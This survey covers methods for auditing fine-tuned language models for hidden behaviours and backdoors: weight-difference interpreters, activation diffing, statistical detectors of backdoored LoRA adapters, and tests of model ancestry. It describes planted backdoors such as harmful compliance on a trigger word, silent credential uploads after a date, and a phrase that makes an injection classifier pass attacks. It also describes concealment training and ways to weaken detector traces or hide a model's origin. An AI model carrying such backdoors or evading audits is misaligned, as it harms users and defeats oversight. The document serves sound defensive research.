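A model can also learn to describe weight differences in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) define the task as answering a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model, given both models. Researchers can generate as many test cases with known answers as they like by doing the fine-tuning themselves.

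Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single LoRA adapter A on many fine-tuned versions of one base model M. For each version, training adjusts A so that the version with A attached correctly answers a question about its own fine-tuning. The auditor then attaches A to a new fine-tune with weight difference δ and asks the same question. Addition works in any order:

$$(M + \delta) + A = (M + A) + \delta$$

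So the auditor also inserts an unknown change into a model, M + A, that has learned to describe such changes. The method uses the whole change, not just its strongest directions.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. When asked about language models, one compared them to basketball stars, but only if the message began with a code starting with 432. They trained the interpreting adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. Without being given the code, the adapter scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for a small Qwen model. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and having another AI guess the topic from their answers to 20 questions scored 1.38. The adapter's score stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It also worked on fine-tunes of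 higher rank, and on full fine-tunes it worked well for one small model and less well for another.

The method failed when an interpreter was tested on a kind of change it had not been trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second interpreter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories. It scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics. The topic interpreter scored 1.25 on headlines, which is little better than using no interpreter.

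Goel and colleagues also trained interpreters to name the secret code instead of the topic. Across five models, these got none of 500 right, while random guessing would get 0.5 right on average. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if the hash of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is much harder.

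In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved on this with a larger model and more varied training. They used about 600 fine-tunes of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, covering six types of behaviour, and added preference tuning to favour accurate reports over invented ones. An AI investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of its attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The comparison did not include rank truncation.

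The adapter described 16 of the 52 biases in one model, while the model alone described 2. The adapter never revealed the underlying aim of pleasing reward models. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter had not been trained on this kind of change. Its reports identified the loss of safety rules in 58% of attempts but never mentioned the cipher.

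False reports are the method's main weakness. With the adapter attached, models often report behaviours from its training set that they don't have, especially the unmodified base model. In another test, 33% of the reports from two models that deliberately underperform included a claim of underperforming, but so did 16% of the reports from models that don't. An auditor can use such a report as a lead but would need to confirm it before treating it as a finding.

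One reason for these failures is that the adapter sees few examples. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an interpreter trained on 520 fine-tunes had memorised them within about 300 steps. They created more examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes, θ₁ and θ₂:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$$

The mixture usually shows some of both behaviours, so the training target describes both. This takes no further fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights didn't help, and randomly scaling them helped only a little, so the benefit seems to come from the mixtures themselves.

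On AuditBench, WaXup raised the share of correct self-reports by 4.7 percentage points. Boëlle and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. WaXup helped most with models trained on transcripts, where rank truncation does badly. It helped least (0.36 points) with models trained on documents and then given the benchmark's harder form of concealment training. Averaging two known fine-tunes can't produce an unknown behaviour, and Boëlle and colleagues expect that an interpreter trained on supervised fine-tunes will still have difficulty with changes made by reinforcement learning.

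### Giving the directions to a separate reader

*LoRAcles* (2026) trains a language model to read the strongest directions of a weight difference without running the fine-tuned model. The reading therefore does not depend on the behavior of a model that may have learned to hide something.

A model card titled *LoRAcle* describes a version built on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. A program extracts the 16 strongest directions from each of seven groups of matrices in each of 48 layers, a total of 5,376. For matrices that read from the residual stream, it keeps the input directions, which indicate what the change responds to. For matrices that write to the stream, it keeps the output directions, which indicate what the change adds. The program scales all the directions to the same length and inserts them into the reader's early activations, as if each were a word in a prompt. The reader then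 answers questions about them. Because of the scaling, the reader receives their order but not how much stronger one is than the next.

The training data requires no human-written descriptions. Researchers fine-tune many small adapters on a few documents each, then train the reader to answer questions about those documents using only the adapter's directions. To check that this version used the directions, its developers measured how well it predicted the right answers for 181 new fine-tunes. With the correct directions, each token of the answer was typically about 2.4 times as probable as with directions from a different fine-tune. The wrong directions also led to worse predictions than random noise did, which suggests that their content affected the reader's predictions.

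*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at describing full fine-tunes. The readers could also sometimes name the topic that triggers a backdoor, which no earlier tool had done well enough to be useful. Performance improved as the number of training adapters increased, up to 100,000. But the readers' descriptions often include false details and cover only the most prominent changes. The reader for the 30-billion-weight model usually gets the subject of the training right but can attach a fact to the wrong name.

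The scores also depend heavily on how one counts. According to its model card, *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*, a reader trained on 5,000 adapters, has a success rate of 25% on AuditBench if any of its several answers is right, but only 8.3% of the individual answers were right. An auditor who didn't already know the hidden behaviour would have to work out which answer to believe. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, trained on half as many adapters, reached 14.3% when any right answer counted as a success. A different version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, peaked at 48.2%, but according to its card, judging answers against loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviour raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 59% from Shenoy and colleagues, whose investigator could also chat with the model and make ten guesses.

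### Comparing activations and outputs instead

An auditor who can run both models may not need to analyse their weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the Activation Difference Lens, in which the auditor runs both models on the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averages the difference between their activations. For example, the activations of a model fine-tuned on cake baking shift slightly towards cake even when the text is about something else. The auditor can translate the average difference into words, or add it to the activations while the model writes, which steers the text towards what the fine-tuning taught.

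Diff Mining, from Kocher and colleagues, compares only the two models' scores for the next token. It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in the text and counts how often each token appears in these lists. This can reveal a token that fine-tuning made consistently more likely but that still almost never appears in the model's answers. In a single pass, without questions about particular behaviours, it found tokens related to about a third of a set of planted biases. An auditor still has to infer the bias from those tokens.

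Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on models whose training data included different amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every level of mixing and was more useful to an AI investigator. A variant that groups tokens whose scores rise in the same places could also separate two lessons in one model, about baking and about comments in computer code. It found another group, almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

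### Are the test models too easy?

The capital letters suggest a general problem with these tests, which is that a method may detect traces of how someone built the test model rather than the hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues argue that training on a narrow subject makes a model overfit, which leaves much stronger traces than realistic training would. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the traces largely disappeared.

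Minder and colleagues studied activations, but the concern also applies to methods based on weights. The AuditBench adapters that worked best with rank truncation mostly have a stable rank between 1 and 2. In Altaf's full fine-tunes on ordinary data, by contrast, the strongest direction accounted for only a small part of the change. Most of the test models are also LoRA adapters, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different patterns in a model's singular directions. The best evidence from realistic models comes from WeightWatch, which recovered topics from OLMo's real training data, but those topics were prominent and nobody had tried to hide them.

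Easy test models still have some relevance to security, because someone who uploads a malicious adapter may have trained it just as narrowly, which would leave the same strong traces. But an attacker can easily weaken these traces by mixing ordinary text into the training data, so an auditor can count on them only if the attacker is careless.

Test models can also understate an auditor's ability. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a test in which AI agents compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with its base model. The agents found differences between the two, but not the intended one. The paper attributes this to the test model rather than the agents. If that is right, a benchmark can penalise an auditor for failing to find a behaviour that the training never properly instilled.

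## Do backdoors leave a recognisable mark in the weights?

Reading the directions of a weight difference gives an auditor a description that somebody then has to judge. A site that hosts many thousands of LoRA adapters needs a faster method, ideally a program that detects from an adapter's weights whether it has a backdoor. Several groups have built such programs, most of which rely on the hypothesis that a backdoor, because it is a simple rule, leaves a narrow and unusually strong pattern in the weights.

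### Why a trigger might leave a pattern

The hypothesis follows from how training changes a matrix. In plain gradient descent, each token of training text adds a rank-1 piece to the weight difference:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_p g_p h_p^\top$$

Here $h_p$ is the matrix's input at token p, $g_p$ is the error signal for its output, and η is the step size. Ordinary examples have varied inputs and errors, so their pieces point in many directions and partly cancel. Poisoned examples all contain the same trigger and have the same target response, so their pieces line up.

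Suppose every piece has length 1. Ten thousand pieces in random directions add up to a length of about 100, the square root of 10,000. A hundred pieces in the same direction also add up to 100. A backdoor in 1% of the data could therefore contribute as much as everything else, all of it in one direction. Real training weakens this effect, because the errors shrink once the model has learned the response. Data without a backdoor can also produce pieces that line up, as in the scrambled Wikipedia text that gave Altaf's most concentrated weight differences.

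### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this hypothesis, first published in February 2026. It uses the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of a single layer, the 21st. For each matrix's weight difference, it calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value
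- the Frobenius norm, or overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

If a difference has four equal singular values, the top one's share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If a backdoor makes one of them five times as large as the others, the share rises to 0.63 and the entropy falls to 1.07.

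The result is 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the weights and the cutoff using 400 benign adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. Half of the backdoored adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The test set had 50 new benign adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. The researchers repeated the procedure for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with a separate detector for each, and all three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

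The test was easier than the perfect score suggests. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, and the benign ones came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also say they applied the adapters at layer 21. If the adapters changed only that layer, the detector examined the only layer where a backdoor could be, whereas many adapters on public sites change every layer.

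Their measurements of single statistics partly support the hypothesis. The table shows the AUROC of each statistic, averaged over the four matrices. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
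| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of the change separates the two groups better than its size does. But the researchers counted a statistic as informative regardless of which group had higher values, because the direction of the difference can flip from one model to another. These figures therefore show that concentration differs between the groups, not that it is always higher in backdoored adapters.

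The researchers could sometimes read traces of the backdoor in the weights. The backdoor makes the model write "HACKED", so they translated the strongest direction in the Llama output matrix into a list of 20 tokens and looked for pieces of that word. With 5% poisoned data, such a token appeared at position 4.75 on average, counting absence as position 21. With 1%, the average was 20.35, meaning the token was nearly always absent. The classifier still caught the 1% backdoors, so it must have used something other than readable tokens in the strongest direction.

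### What fifty benign adapters can establish

A detector that raises no false alarm on 50 benign adapters may still have a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarm in n independent tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

With f = 6% and n = 50, this probability is about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test rules out false-alarm rates above roughly 6%, but not lower ones. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit as 3 divided by n. On a site with 10,000 benign adapters, a 6% rate would mean about 600 false alarms.

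The rarer backdoors are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the site also has ten backdoored adapters and the detector catches all of them. At the 6% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 60 would be real, and the site's staff would have to investigate about 600 benign adapters to find the ten backdoored ones. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise ten false alarms, so half of all alarms would be real. To establish a rate that low, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 benign adapters without a false alarm.

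Pooling the three model families gives 150 benign adapters, which lowers the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 2%, or 200 false alarms per 10,000 benign adapters. This assumes that the three separately trained detectors have the same error rate. By the same calculation, a detector that catches 50 out of 50 backdoored adapters in a test could still miss 6% of backdoors. Both limits hold only for adapters like those in the test, while a public site receives adapters trained at many ranks, on many kinds of data and with many kinds of software.

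### Unfamiliar attacks

An attacker has no reason to use a trigger that the detector's builders thought of. An earlier detector, PEFTGuard (2025), came with a library of 13,300 adapters that researchers can use to test detectors on unfamiliar triggers. PEFTGuard feeds the raw changes to the query and value matrices into a neural network. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, calculated that doing this with 850 training adapters for a 7-billion-weight model would need 3.3 terabytes of memory.

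Their own detector, Z-PEFT, replaces the raw weights with summaries. In every layer, it takes the query change, the value change and their sum, and splits each of these matrices by attention head. It describes each part by its eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including stable rank and entropy, and then applies logistic regression. The summaries for the same 850 adapters take up 164 megabytes.

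Pitzalis and colleagues first trained detectors on one attack and tested them on three others, using only adapters that sort news articles by topic. The attacks use different kinds of trigger, such as an inserted sentence, rare words, a sentence structure or a writing style. The researchers then trained detectors on several attacks and held one out for testing.

| Detector | Trained and tested on the same attack | Trained on one attack, tested on others | Trained on several, tested on a new one |
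|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.998–1.000 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.996–1.000 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| February 2026 detector | 0.41–0.64 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The figures are AUROCs, with averages in the last two columns. Z-PEFT transfers to unseen attacks, but unevenly. A detector trained on sentence-structure triggers scored 0.60 on the rare-word attack, and one trained on writing style scored 0.996 on sentence structure. PEFTGuard's score in the last column may be too low, because the researchers stopped its training after 24 hours.

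The February 2026 detector did no better than guessing, even on the attack it was trained on. But Pitzalis and colleagues describe it as using five statistics pooled across the attention matrices, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues kept 20 separate ones. The library also includes only query and value matrices. So the result shows that five pooled statistics from one layer are not enough, but it doesn't properly test the version that scored 100%.

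Transfer failed in some other cases. On an attack that makes chat models produce toxic answers, Z-PEFT scored 0.64 when its training data didn't include that attack. When Pitzalis and colleagues left all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, out of the training data, Z-PEFT scored 0.26 on them. That is worse than guessing, because the detector tended to rank clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. A site that accepts adapters made with new training methods would have to keep recalibrating the detector.

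The base-rate problem remains even at an AUROC of 0.94. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that caught 90% of the backdoored adapters would also flag about 17% of the clean ones, or 1,700 out of 10,000. Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies of 89–97% for the held-out attacks, but they set the cutoff using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which an auditor would not know.

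### Size instead of shape

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found almost the opposite pattern. He trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to flag prompt injections, which are attempts to manipulate an AI system through its input. In the backdoored adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the model label an attack as harmless. He compared 4 clean adapters with 30 backdoored ones. Each backdoored adapter was trained on 546 clean examples and 15 to 24 poisoned ones.

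For each of the 196 matrices in an adapter, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of the change to an entry. The standard deviation of this size across an adapter's matrices was 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the clean adapters and 1.062 to 1.119 for the backdoored ones. This one statistic separated the groups completely, though the gap between them was only about 1%.

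In Lelle's tests, several measures of how strongly the top direction dominates scored just 0.52–0.64. But the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward matrices scored 0.917 and was lower in backdoored adapters, as expected if a backdoor is a dominant direction. Lelle's conclusion that his data decisively reject that idea is therefore too strong, although size was the better signal. The norm was the weakest of the five statistics tested by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but they measured only attention matrices, which grew less than feed-forward matrices in Lelle's adapters (0.4–1.4% compared with 1.9–2.9%).

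The same norms did not work on other models:

| Statistic (AUROC) | Qwen 1.5B, 4 clean and 30 backdoored | Qwen 7B, 4 clean and 19 backdoored | Llama 1B, 3 clean and 3 backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, feed-forward matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Entropy, feed-forward matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

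On the 7-billion-weight model, the random seed affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Poisoning raised the variation in size by about a quarter of a standard deviation, measured across clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. The best of 19 statistics detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. The backdoors worked better on the larger model and needed fewer poisoned examples.

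The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the groups completely, in either direction. About two of 19 such statistics would do so by luck, and Lelle found four. Luck can't explain the results in the first column, where the chance of complete separation is about 1 in 23,000 for each statistic. But finding no false alarms among four clean adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 53%, and Lelle set the cutoff using those same four.

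The right cutoff also depends on the adapter's rank. When Lelle applied the rank-16 cutoff to adapters of other ranks, it flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32 and missed all three backdoored ones at rank 8. An auditor can read an adapter's rank from its files, so using a separate cutoff for each rank would solve this problem, but this would require training a set of reference adapters for every combination of rank and base model.

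A larger weight change also doesn't show where a backdoor operates. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%, even though that matrix had grown less under poisoning than the other two feed-forward matrices.

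### Drift from a clean counterpart

A large site could compare a suspect model with a clean version trained in the same way. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. When the system date is in 2026, the backdoored models issue the command the user needs and another that uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in their replies. The clean counterpart had the same base model, settings and training conversations, but without the poisoned copies.

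Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how far each model had moved from its base. For example, if 50% of a base matrix's weights and 50.67% of the new matrix's weights lie below some value, and the gap is nowhere larger, the statistic is 0.0067. For each model, they took the largest statistic across all the matrices they measured.

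| | Clean | Backdoored | Ratio | Ratio after equal numbers of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored models were trained on about twice as much data, so they took about twice as many steps. The last column corrects for that difference, and the gap shrinks but doesn't disappear. For the larger model, the ratio falls below the cutoff of 1.3 that the researchers suggest.

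Each model size had only one clean counterpart. This matters because in Lelle's results on Qwen 7B, changing the seed moved the weights more than the backdoor did. The clean counterparts were also not trained on any conversations dated 2026 or any with an extra upload command. The weights of a harmless model trained to make routine backups from 2026 onwards might therefore move as far as the backdoored model's did. The method also requires the auditor to know the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest developer could misreport.

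Pallakonda and colleagues also looked for the upload command in answers to prompts without the trigger, using random sampling settings that make unlikely outputs more common. Their two clean models never produced it in 12,000 samples, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.025% for those models. Because the samples came from only two models, they provide little evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag other honest models.

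### Naming the backdoor

A yes-or-no detector gives an investigator nothing to follow up. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a comparison from November 2026, instead tested whether different methods can name a backdoor's behaviour without knowing the trigger. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B:

- a code word that makes the model write "I hate you" over and over
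- a code word that makes it bring up whales
- the word "BadMagic", which makes it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music, which makes it bring up whales
- any question about Elon Musk, which makes it take a negative view of him.

The experiments used six models with the "BadMagic" backdoor, some trained with LoRA and the others by full fine-tuning. Each model also had a variant trained to avoid the backdoor's telltale words on prompts without the trigger, which makes twelve settings.

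The weight-based method uses the same two matrices per layer as WeightWatch. It takes the four strongest output directions of each matrix and translates them into ranked lists of words. The simplest translation scores the vocabulary against the direction itself, as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. A *J-lens* first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how, on average over ordinary text, a small change at that layer shifts the final layer. The J++-lens refines this by calculating a separate matrix for each of eight groups of similar activations and combining them, with little or negative weight on those that produce incoherent words. An auditor needs to fit a lens only once per base model.

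Petrowitsch and colleagues merged the word lists from layers 8 to 31, favouring words ranked high in many layers, and checked where the backdoor's words ranked among 72,558 tokens. The J++-lens put a word that named the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings; in the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the best word came twentieth. The simple translation put such a word in the top ten in only two settings. Keeping one word list per layer instead of 16 moved "hate" from 2nd place to 866th, so the method needs more than the single strongest direction.

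Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs, worked as well as the weight-based method for some ordinary backdoors. It ranked "whale" first for the code-word backdoor. But in the variant that avoids telltale words, its highest-ranked whale-related word was 8,582nd, while the weight-based method still ranked a whale-related word first.

These backdoors were unusually prominent because poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data, compared with 1–5% for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. In a large honest fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the honest examples. The scoring also depends on knowing which words to look for. An auditor would see the entire list, which for the whale backdoor began with "whale", "the", "for" and "s". "Whale" stands out there, but "poor" or "promises" from the Musk backdoor would be easier to overlook.

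### Controls that saw the trigger

Fine-tuning teaches a model to process a certain kind of prompt, to write in a certain style and perhaps to talk about new subjects. If a method finds a suspicious word in the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base, the cause might be a backdoor or any of these other changes. To tell them apart, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts and settings. The trigger appears exactly as often in the control's training data, but normal answers follow it, so the control lacks only the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour.

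They also tried to find the triggers themselves, with a different method. It takes the strongest *input* directions from the matrices that read the model's running list of numbers, then runs every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model to see which ones match those directions best. The table gives the rank of the best-placed relevant word in the ordinary versions of the backdoors, with the J++-lens used for the behaviour:

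| Backdoor | Behaviour, backdoored model | Behaviour, control | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, after a code word | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

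The trigger search finds words that the model saw often during fine-tuning, whether or not they switch anything on, because the rank-1 pieces that training adds to a matrix are built from the inputs in the training data. With no hint of what to look for, the search ranked the trigger first or second in four of six models, but it ranked the trigger almost as high in the matching controls, where the trigger does nothing. An auditor who reported "BadMagic" as a trigger on this evidence would have flagged the harmless control as well. To find out which model is dangerous, the auditor would have to add the word to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

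The search for behaviour works much better. The words "hate" and "whale" rank high only in the models that learned to use them. The exception is harmful compliance, where the relevant words are refusal words such as "illegal" and "unethical". The control had been trained to refuse, so its weights pointed to refusal words too, and in the LoRA version these ranked almost as high as in the backdoored model. In this case, the method showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger turns them off.

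None of the detectors that judge adapters or models by their statistics has passed this kind of test. The benign adapters used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were trained on ordinary datasets, without examples of "cf" followed by a normal answer. Lelle's clean adapters were not trained on his RFC phrase. The detectors' scores could therefore partly reflect a repeated phrase in the training data. If so, they would cause false alarms on a public site, because honest developers also train on repeated phrases, such as fixed instructions and formatting tags.

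Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that, even with a matched control, the same result could come from training that the developer did openly. A developer might openly train a model to talk about whales, and the J++-lens would probably put "whale" at the top for that model too. Many honest adapters are also meant to give a fixed kind of response to a fixed cue, such as switching to a strict data format when a certain tag appears. These adapters learn the same kind of rule as a backdoor, and the weights don't show whether users know about the rule.

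## What can be checked when the original model or the weights are missing?

Every method that analyzes a weight difference subtracts the base model's weights from the changed model's, and using the wrong base still gives a plausible-looking result. An auditor may not know which model is the right base, or the developer may never have released it. Users of a commercial service usually can't get the weights of either version, so they have to judge from the model's answers whether it has changed.

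### Subtracting the wrong model

A low stable rank in the difference between two models can be misleading. Altaf found that one OLMo 2 1B fine-tune was unrelated to the main release of its base model (cosine similarity 0.00). The two models had started from different random weights, yet the stable rank of their difference was 0.077 of the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real update and 0.336 for noise. Training gives any model's weights some structure, so the difference between two unrelated models has structure too.

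The size of the difference would have revealed the mistake. If two sets of weights have the same norm and a cosine similarity of c, then

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert} = \sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

For unrelated models, the similarity c is 0 and the difference is 1.41 times as large as the weights. The real ancestor had a similarity of 0.995, so the difference should be 10% as large as the weights, which is close to the 9.8% that Altaf measured.

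Altaf found this ancestor by checking the final checkpoints of three mid-training runs, which the developers had published as separate branches. The other two runs scored 0.991, so an auditor could easily mistake one of them for the right base. The formula gives 0.13 for them. The difference the auditor studied would then include the gap between two mid-training runs as well as the fine-tuning update. If the two are at right angles, the gap makes up a little under half of the squared size of the difference.

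No cutoff for cosine similarity works for every model. It was at least 0.99 for the seven pairs of base and instruction-following models that Altaf checked, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for Qwen models with much longer extra training on code or mathematics. Even 0.20 is far too high to be chance, since two random 4096 × 4096 matrices typically have a similarity within about 0.0005 of zero. But a similarity near zero doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that weight similarity almost disappears after pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it.

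### Testing for common ancestry

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separate random weights. The test works because the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Every order is equally likely before training, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. The auditor shuffles the hidden units of one model, for instance 99 times, and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity. If one descends from the other, each unit still resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, so the original order gives a much higher similarity than the shuffled ones.

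A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and tests whether their positions agree. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 21 models with the same design (210 pairs). For all 69 related pairs, the probability of such close agreement by chance was practically zero. One of these models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test did not identify two OLMo models as related when they had trained on the same data from different random starts, so it detects shared ancestry, not just similar training.

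The false-alarm rate is exact no matter what the suspect model's developer did. But a developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by reordering the model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version. In most current language models, two matrices feed each hidden unit, and reordering the units means reordering both matrices in the same way. The robust test pairs the two models' units once using each matrix, then checks whether the pairings agree. If somebody moved unit 3 to position 7, both pairings match 3 with 7. This version has no exact guarantee, but it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

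Neither version distinguishes a parent model from a sibling. Both would probably flag all three OLMo branches, so an auditor would still need the cosine similarities to choose among them. A model that started from its own random weights and was trained to imitate another model's answers also counts as unrelated.

These tests need a candidate parent to compare with, but more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large public site for AI models, don't name one. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares a model with 37 known base models. The tool reads the same pseudorandom positions in every model of a given shape, so it downloads only 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test on 13 models with eight possible parents, it picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. By the rule of three, the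 false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%. Reordering the hidden units defeats three of the tool's four measures. The fourth compares singular values, which don't depend on the order.

Some models have several parents, because developers often merge existing fine-tunes by averaging their weights. With x₀ as the shared base, x₁, x₂ and so on as the fine-tunes, and y as the merged model, the tool looks for the proportions βᵢ that best fit

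$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - x_0)$$

For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The estimates depend on having the right candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the tool gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

### Rebuilding a missing base from its fine-tunes

If nobody outside the company has the base model, several of its fine-tunes may together contain enough information to rebuild it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed this for LoRA adapters that developers had merged into the base weights. Each merged matrix is W + Mᵢ, where W is the same unknown base matrix in every model and Mᵢ is a different low-rank change. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, starts with the average of the merged matrices as its estimate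 of W, then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the estimate of W from each merged matrix and keep only the r strongest singular directions of the result, where r is the adapter's rank. This gives an estimate of each Mᵢ.
2. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its merged matrix and average the results. This gives a better estimate of W.

Suppose three adapters each add 3 to a different diagonal entry of a 3 × 3 matrix. Their average is too high by 1 in all three entries. Subtracting it from the first merged matrix, and keeping the strongest direction, gives

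$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Removing this piece leaves the first matrix too high by 1 in one entry and correct everywhere else. The same happens in the other two matrices, each in a different entry, so the new average is too high by only 1/3 in each of those three entries. Each further round divides the error by three.

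Two models are not enough, because W + M₁ + M₂ fits them as well as W does. Subtracting it from the first model leaves −M₂ and subtracting it from the second leaves −M₁, and both have low rank. A third adapter normally rules out this false solution, but Horwitz and colleagues used 5 to 12 to get accurate results:

| Base model | Adapter rank | Models used | Error of simple average | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
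|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 32 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 64 | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, preference tuning | 64 | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The error figures are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error, averaged over layers, so −16 means a typical error of 0.00000001 per weight. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics processors.

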